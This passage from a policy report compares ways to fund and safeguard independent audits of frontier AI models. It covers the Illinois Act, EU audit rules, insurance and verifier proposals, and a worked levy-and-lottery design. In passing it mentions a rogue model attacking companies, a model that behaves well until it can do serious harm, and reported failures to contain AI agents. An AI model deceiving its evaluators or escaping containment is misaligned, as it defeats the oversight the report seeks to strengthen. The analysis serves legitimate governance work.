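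Developers have 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to Morrison Foerster, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. Without the removed evidence, they are in much the same position as the public when judging the auditor's reasoning. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years, so an investigator might still obtain it later.

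A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For any company large enough to need an audit, the first penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent. The summaries mention no penalty for an auditor who is too lenient, and no body that inspects the auditors' work as the PCAOB does for auditors of public companies.

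The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing unresolved risks, and could serve as evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A developer choosing between two qualified auditors might therefore prefer the one who puts less in writing.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. The best argument for a trial is that it would help a developer find and fix problems. It would also show the developer how strict an auditor is before the developer has to hire one and publish its findings.

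The Act requires large frontier developers to pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law. That money funds the agency, but each developer still pays its own auditor.

A developer may eventually be able to follow federal rules instead of Illinois's. Illinois can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements, including those on independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent to its own. The accord is unlikely to qualify as it stands, because it is voluntary and has no independence test.

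### Ten years with the same auditor

Europe has more experience with audits of this kind. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to have an independent audit every year at its own expense. The platform chooses the auditor, within these limits:

- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
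- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor has a right to access the platform's data and premises and to have its questions answered. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it but may remove confidential information. The European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete version, whereas regulators in Illinois do not, according to Morrison Foerster.

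An auditor might go easy on a platform in the hope of selling it a larger consulting contract. The 12-month rule addresses that temptation, which a ban on bonuses would not. But ten years is a long time for an auditor to hold the audit contract, since even a three-year limit did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest.

The platforms published their first audits in late 2024. Most hired one of the large accounting firms, while X chose FTI Consulting and Wikipedia's owner chose Holistic AI, a smaller specialist. Several platforms received negative opinions, so auditors are evidently willing to criticise clients that chose and paid them.

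Those negative opinions are less severe than they sound, because failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with a minor fault in its complaints form can get the same overall result as one that ignored a serious risk to children. An auditor can therefore give a negative opinion without reporting a serious failure. To find out whether the auditors were lenient, someone would have to re-examine the same obligations and compare the results.

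The Commission's own investigations could have provided that comparison, but some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations the Commission was already investigating. The uncertain legal position was a good reason not to give one. However, this removed the cases in which an outsider could most easily have checked the auditors' judgment.

### Europe's code for AI developers

The EU's AI Act applies to the developers themselves, who can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate those models for severe risks. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI notes that these evaluators must get adequate access, information and time.

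The time requirement is useful because even an unbiased evaluator can miss things in two days. But the code lets developers choose their evaluators and doesn't set up an independent fund to pay them.

Developers can also go without an outside evaluator if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is much like the rule of necessity for judges. It is reasonable in a field with so few evaluators, but a developer that doesn't want outsiders has little reason to search very hard.

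AVERI has tested a way to give evaluators access that requires less trust in the developer. Evaluators who test a model over the internet normally reveal their questions to the developer, which could use them to prepare its next model. In a pilot in the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google put the questions and a small Gemini model into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side could freely inspect. Both sides approved the code beforehand, and only AVERI could read and grade the answers.

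AVERI's evaluation was unusually independent because AVERI took no payment and Google never saw the questions. However, Google's services helped to verify the enclave, and AVERI could not inspect all the code. AVERI gave its results to Google confidentially and published no safety score, so the public did not learn whether the model was safe.

### Voluntary standards for auditors

Some organisations have written standards for people who evaluate AI systems, including AEF-1, from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 relies partly on disclosure. A duty to disclose funding would have let all the mathematicians who worked on the FrontierMath benchmark decide whether to take part knowing that OpenAI was paying for it, but OpenAI would still have been paying.

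ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, applies to firms that certify companies' AI management systems, the procedures companies use to assign responsibility, assess risks and correct mistakes. It builds on a general standard that bars certifiers from selling advice on setting up such systems. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason not to be too lenient.

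The company still chooses and pays its certifier. A certificate shows only that the company has suitable procedures and follows them, so a developer could have excellent procedures for recording risks and still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

Desai mentions a newer product that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Repeated tests could catch problems that appear after the first audit. They also mean that the auditor earns four fees a year, which it would lose if the company replaced it.

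### What developers still decide

Here are the report's five questions applied to the accord and to the rules in Illinois and Europe.

| | White House accord | Illinois, from 2028 | EU platform audits | EU code for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Not specified; the developer hires the auditor | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The platform; the fee can't depend on the result | No independent fund |
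| Who picks the judge? | The developer | The developer, subject to the ban on financial interests | The platform, subject to limits on other services | The developer |
| Who can end the relationship? | The developer | The developer can hire someone else each year | The platform at any time; the law after ten years | The developer |
| Who sets the scope and access? | The auditor checks controls that the developer designs | The Act and the developer's own framework; the auditor gets reasonably necessary access | The law, with a right to data and premises | The code, with adequate access, information and time |
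| Who controls publication? | No known duty to publish | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | The platform publishes the report without confidential material | The developer reports to the EU's AI Office |

The rules have made the most progress on auditors' access and the form of their payment, and the least on limiting a developer's power to choose its auditor and replace it after a critical report. When a listed American company changes its financial auditor, it must announce the change and describe any recent disagreements, and the departing auditor can say publicly whether the description is right. No such duty appears in the law firms' summaries of the Illinois Act. A developer under the Act could receive a harsh audit in 2028, publish a redacted copy and hire a different firm in 2029 without explaining why.

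## Would the funding arrangements proposed for AI auditing work?

In the most promising arrangement, developers pay a compulsory levy, and a body they don't control spends it on auditors that it assigns to them at random. An auditor would then have no reason to please a developer to get a fee or another contract. It would still need the developer's evidence, so a law would have to guarantee access. Its staff might also still hope to work for the developer. Most other proposals for private auditing let the developer choose its auditor, or rely on insurers who would pay only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe.

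### Developers pay, with safeguards

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that could work even while developers pay their auditors. Standard contract terms would stop a developer from shopping for an auditor who asks for less access. Other rules would limit shareholding, require disclosure of financial ties, and impose a waiting period on staff who move between an auditor and a developer. The lead auditor might have to sign the findings, a rule that has improved financial audits. A body like the PCAOB would inspect the auditors and could have a second firm repeat an audit.

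Miles Brundage launched AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI. They know the work well, but their employers could benefit from a larger market for audits.

The price of an audit is unlikely to deter developers. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one relying less on the company's own statements would cost $1 million or more. Developers could start buying these audits without waiting for a new law.

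But the developer still chooses its auditor. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that this could lead to the kind of "rubber stamping" seen before the 2008 financial crisis. They don't recommend a particular alternative because there is little evidence on which would work best, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026. The six companies in the White House accord are instead due to hire their own auditors by 31 December.

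The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A lenient audit could protect a developer by giving it a certificate to show its critics.

Among the safeguards, inspection and repeated measurements have a much better record than disclosure, which made advice worse in the coin-jar experiment. The proposal therefore depends heavily on its inspector of auditors, the part that needs a law to give it real power.

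### A common fund

A developer could pay for audits without paying its own auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe a fund that would work like this:

1. Each leading developer contributes a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%.
2. An independent non-profit runs the fund and sets the qualifications for assessors.
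3. The fund chooses and pays the assessors.
4. After a set period, assessors move to a different company.

Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

A company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Six such companies would raise $60 million to $300 million. Even the lower figure would pay for about 60 audits at $1 million each, so the fund could probably afford the work.

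Making the fund independent of its contributors would be harder. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to provide the first money. Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility. To keep the fund independent, Koivula and Tlaie would have a separate non-profit run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

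That would help, but nearly all the fund's money would come from developers, so it would lack the protection the Health Effects Institute gets from having funders who want different answers. Each developer might welcome a harsh report about a competitor, but none would want a testing method that made every model look dangerous. The fund could gradually come to prefer methods that suit the whole industry, even if it never favoured a particular company.

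A developer could also leave the scheme after a bad report unless the law required it to pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them. The industry would no longer control who runs the scheme, but paying the fees would still be voluntary. Congress considered a similar assignment system for credit ratings in 2010, but the SEC never created it.

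### Licensed verifiers

Private companies could take over much of a regulator's work. In what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", the government would set the safety results it wants and license private organisations to check them. Every developer would have to hire one of these organisations, which would compete for the business. Supporters argue that the organisations would understand frontier models better than legislators do and could update their methods faster. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* says that such a market would reward rigour.

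Dean Ball, a policy writer, favours a voluntary version. According to Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, developers that joined would gain protection from some lawsuits and could leave at any time, losing only that protection. A verifier would therefore have to worry that a strict report might make its client leave.

Fathom backed a California bill, SB 813, based on this idea. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reported in July that the bill had failed, but *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that California had passed it and that certified verifiers would follow by 2028. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

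A federal version, the FRONTIER Act, went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI supports it. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to have a criticism softened before the government saw it.

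Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at LawAI, objects that developers would still hire their own verifiers. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and competition makes this worse because a developer can shop around for a lenient one. The study of car-exhaust tests supports this prediction.

The bill addresses this through government oversight. The Commerce Department could order a further assessment to check a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes. This rule would discourage leniency, though it might also lead cautious verifiers to recommend unnecessary fixes to protect themselves.

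Checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than doing every audit, so Weil goes too far in replying that a government with enough expertise to police verifiers wouldn't need to hand over the work. The PCAOB doesn't audit every listed company, and Gujarat's engineering colleges re-measured only a fifth of the pollution readings.

The bill has two other weaknesses. It leaves the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations, so nobody yet knows how strict they would be. It also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A verifier might lose its licence over a careless approval, but it would rarely have to compensate the victims.

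### Insurers with money at risk

Weil wants insurers to take the verifier's place, and cites product testing as a precedent. Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical goods, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but their customers are usually the people at risk, so they want safe products. AI is different because a rogue model might attack a company that had never used it.

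Under Weil's plan, a developer would have to buy insurance for harm to other people. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. An insurer would examine the developer before setting a price, perhaps by hiring an evaluator, and could require safety improvements as a condition of cover. It would repeat the examination after a significant change, such as a new training run. The insurer would have to pay the claims if it underestimated the risk, and would lose the customer if it charged too much.

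This gives an evaluator a better client than the developer, but only for losses that the insurer would pay. Suppose a policy covers up to $2 billion. These invented figures compare an ordinary failure with a catastrophe:

| | Ordinary failure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $500 million | $1 trillion |
| Chance in a year | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $1 billion |
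| Insurer's expected payment per year | $10 million | $2 million |

The insurer has a financial stake in the whole cost of the ordinary failure but only 0.2% of the cost of the catastrophe. If a safeguard halved the chance of a catastrophe, it would save society an average of $500 million a year but the insurer only $1 million. If testing the safeguard cost $20 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for the test.

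Weil accepts that insurance can't handle the most extreme risks alone. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight. He also argues that many precautions, such as better protection against model theft, reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. This is a good argument for those precautions, but it is less reassuring about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm, because that model might never cause an ordinary claim.

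Several proposals would raise the amount of money at stake:

- **Shared liability:** every developer pays part of the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would encourage developers to monitor one another, and perhaps to insure themselves jointly.
- **A specialised insurer:** Trout (2025) suggests making developers buy cover for catastrophes instead of routine losses, perhaps from an insurer they own together. He would ban "pure captives", in which the insurer belongs to the company it insures. A captive would bring back the problem of a developer paying its own judge.
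- **Government cover:** Trout (2024) proposes that developers of the largest models pay the government for cover, at a price that depends on their risk. The government could pay for much larger losses than a private insurer, though he notes that it could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.
- **Catastrophe bonds:** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes investors putting up money in advance and receiving regular payments from the developer. They lose money if a defined catastrophe happens, so they have a reason to want accurate evaluations.

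Each of these would still have a limit, and beyond it nobody would have more money at stake.

Insurers may also fail to investigate the risks they do cover. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security. Insurers can cover a new risk without records of past losses, as Weil points out they did with satellites, but they can do this by setting a cautious price without learning much about a particular customer. The public would also learn little from a high premium about what is wrong with a model.

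Some insurers would prefer to avoid AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI mistakes. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that this creates openings for other insurers. Trout now works for a new company in the field, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but completed the research before joining it.

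### Government evaluators

Governments could also employ evaluators in a public agency, as Britain has done. Parliament or Congress would fund the agency, the agency would choose its own tests, and a law could give it access to unreleased models. Developers could not then switch to a more lenient evaluator or stop paying the current one.

Few public bodies have enough specialists for this work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. They thought its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far fewer resources.

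*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research centre outside the normal structure of a government department. Such a centre could compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests.

The proposed laboratory would be less independent of politicians, because it would support the Commerce Department in carrying out the president's AI plan. Officials who wanted American companies to lead the world in AI might not welcome a report that made one of those companies delay a model. The American centre is vulnerable too, because a commerce secretary created it. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have established the centre in law.

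Even a law that gives an evaluator secure funding would not necessarily protect the people who run it from dismissal. The president has already dismissed two members of the NTSB. In its clearinghouse proposal, the Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions.

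Brundage and colleagues suggest spreading this risk by letting several governments appoint and remove board members of the body that would oversee auditors. No single government could then replace the whole board. The same idea could protect an international evaluator, if governments were willing to share information about their own companies' models.

### A board to investigate incidents

A permanent, publicly funded board could investigate AI incidents with legal powers like those of the NTSB. Developers would have to report serious incidents promptly, and the board would decide whether to investigate. It could order the developer to preserve its models and records, question staff under subpoena and publish its own conclusions. After the Hugging Face attack, a board with these powers could have ordered OpenAI to give investigators a working copy of the main model, which METR never got to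 use.

The FRONTIER Act would create a few parts of this system. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if people were in imminent danger. The Commerce Department could order an assessment afterwards. But the department's annual report to Congress would include only combined, anonymous information about incidents.

The bill would also allow the department to assign the assessment to the verifier that had approved the model, which would then be investigating its own work. A separate board avoids this problem, and it could also investigate the government. Public evaluators need an outside investigator as much as private companies do. By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, as had OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to LawAI (2026).

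A board's legal power to demand documents covers only those that exist, and developers may write less down if they expect investigators to read it. The board might also need the developer's engineers to explain unfamiliar systems, as the NTSB needs manufacturers to explain theirs. It could reduce this dependence by hiring its own specialists and consulting experts from other developers, though competitors would have their own reasons to find fault.

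The investigations would not have to be very expensive. If each one needed as much computing as METR's at OpenAI (about $400,000), the computing for ten a year would cost about $4 million. The board could pay for the computing itself, which would remove one favour that investigators now accept from developers. But the board would act only after something had gone wrong, so it could not replace audits.

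### A levy and a lottery

Suppose a new law requires six developers to pay 0.06% of their revenue into a fund. An assignment body runs the fund, and nobody on its board works for a developer or an audit firm. Each year, the body commissions five audits of every developer, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception, protection against theft, and management. It pays $1.5 million for each audit, including computing costs.

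| Developer | Revenue | Levy | Cost of its five audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 billion | $24 million | $7.5 million |
| Birch | $30 billion | $18 million | $7.5 million |
| Cedar | $15 billion | $9 million | $7.5 million |
| Damson | $10 billion | $6 million | $7.5 million |
| Elm | $4 billion | $2.4 million | $7.5 million |
| Fir | $1 billion | $0.6 million | $7.5 million |
| **Total** | **$100 billion** | **$60 million** | **$45 million** |

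The assignments work as follows:

1. For each audit, the body lists the qualified firms that have no conflict of interest and draws one by lot.
2. The firm does the audit once a year for two years, then can never audit that developer again.
3. It sends its findings to the body and the developer at the same time.
4. Once all 30 of the year's reports are in, the body draws three by lot and has a second team repeat those audits.

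The repeats cost $4.5 million, which leaves $10.5 million for staff and a reserve.

Alder provides 40% of the money, but it can't withhold its payment or reduce it by getting a better report. A voluntary fund would lose $24 million if Alder left. Alder could still lobby for a lower levy, so the law should set the rate for several years at a time.

The lottery would help even if no auditor changed its behaviour. Suppose four firms can do the audit on biological weapons, and they would find 8, 10, 12 and 14 of a model's 20 faults. If Alder could choose, it might pick the firm that finds only eight. A firm drawn at random would find 11 on average. Firms that no longer had to attract developers might also become stricter, which would raise the average further.

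With only four qualified firms, however, Alder would run out of new auditors for this subject after eight years. If two of the four had conflicts of interest, it would run out after four years. The body would have to train new auditors or let previous ones return after a long gap. The guaranteed fees should attract some new firms, but they might take years to become good at the work.

Repeating a tenth of audits gives firms a fairly weak reason to be careful. Suppose an auditor could gain $200,000 by being lenient, and a second team would notice the leniency 60% of the time. The chance of catching the auditor is 6% (10% × 60%), so taking back the $1.5 million fee would not be enough to make leniency unprofitable on average; the penalty would have to be more than about $3.3 million ($200,000 / 0.06).

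A ban from future draws might be a large enough penalty. If a firm makes a profit of $750,000 a year from this work, a five-year ban would cost it $3.75 million. The body could also repeat a fifth of the audits, as in Gujarat, which would halve the necessary penalty but cost another $4.5 million a year.

The body would need to be careful about whom it punished, because two honest teams can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The body could use that measure to learn how much disagreement is normal, and penalize only firms that ignored evidence or skipped tests.

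### What the design would leave open

The levy and lottery would close some of the channels of dependence better than others.

| Channel | Under this design |
|---|---|
| Fees | Closed, because the body pays the same amount whatever the auditor finds |
| Repeat business | Closed for developers, though firms still want to stay on the body's list |
| Choice of a sympathetic auditor | Closed for individual developers, though the list as a whole could favour the industry |
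| Donations and shares | Open unless the body bans them |
| In-kind support | Closed for the audit itself, but a developer could offer free computing for other work |
| Access | Partly open |
| Future jobs | Open |

The second and third rows show that the body would become powerful. If outsiders could check the draw, it couldn't steer an audit to a favourite firm, but it would still decide which firms were on the list. If the government appointed the body's leaders, a firm might worry about offending the government instead of Alder. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder for the body to drop a firm from the list because of its findings.

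Access would depend on the law. If auditors had a legal right to examine every developer, they would not have to worry that a harsh report on Alder might lead Birch to refuse them access. But Alder could still answer questions slowly or fail to mention an important record, as Boeing did with its fuel-tank study. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, but only if the auditor knows that something is missing.

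Audit firms might also want access for other work. Besides evaluations, METR and Apollo Research do research with developers, and a developer could refuse to take part in a future project. The body could bar its auditors from such research during an assignment, but this might drive away the firms with the most useful experience.

The prospect of future jobs is the hardest conflict of interest to remove because it tempts individual auditors, whoever employs them. Suppose a tester earns $180,000 a year and Alder would pay her $540,000. Over the next five years, she would earn $1.8 million more at Alder. A rule that made her wait a year before moving would reduce the gain to $1.44 million, which would still give her a strong reason to stay on good terms with Alder.

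A longer wait would weaken the temptation but make the job less attractive to good testers. Higher pay would help with both problems, but the levy could not fund salaries that match what developers offer. Giving 100 testers an extra $100,000 each would cost $10 million a year, a sixth of the fund, and would close less than a third of the gap between her pay and Alder's.
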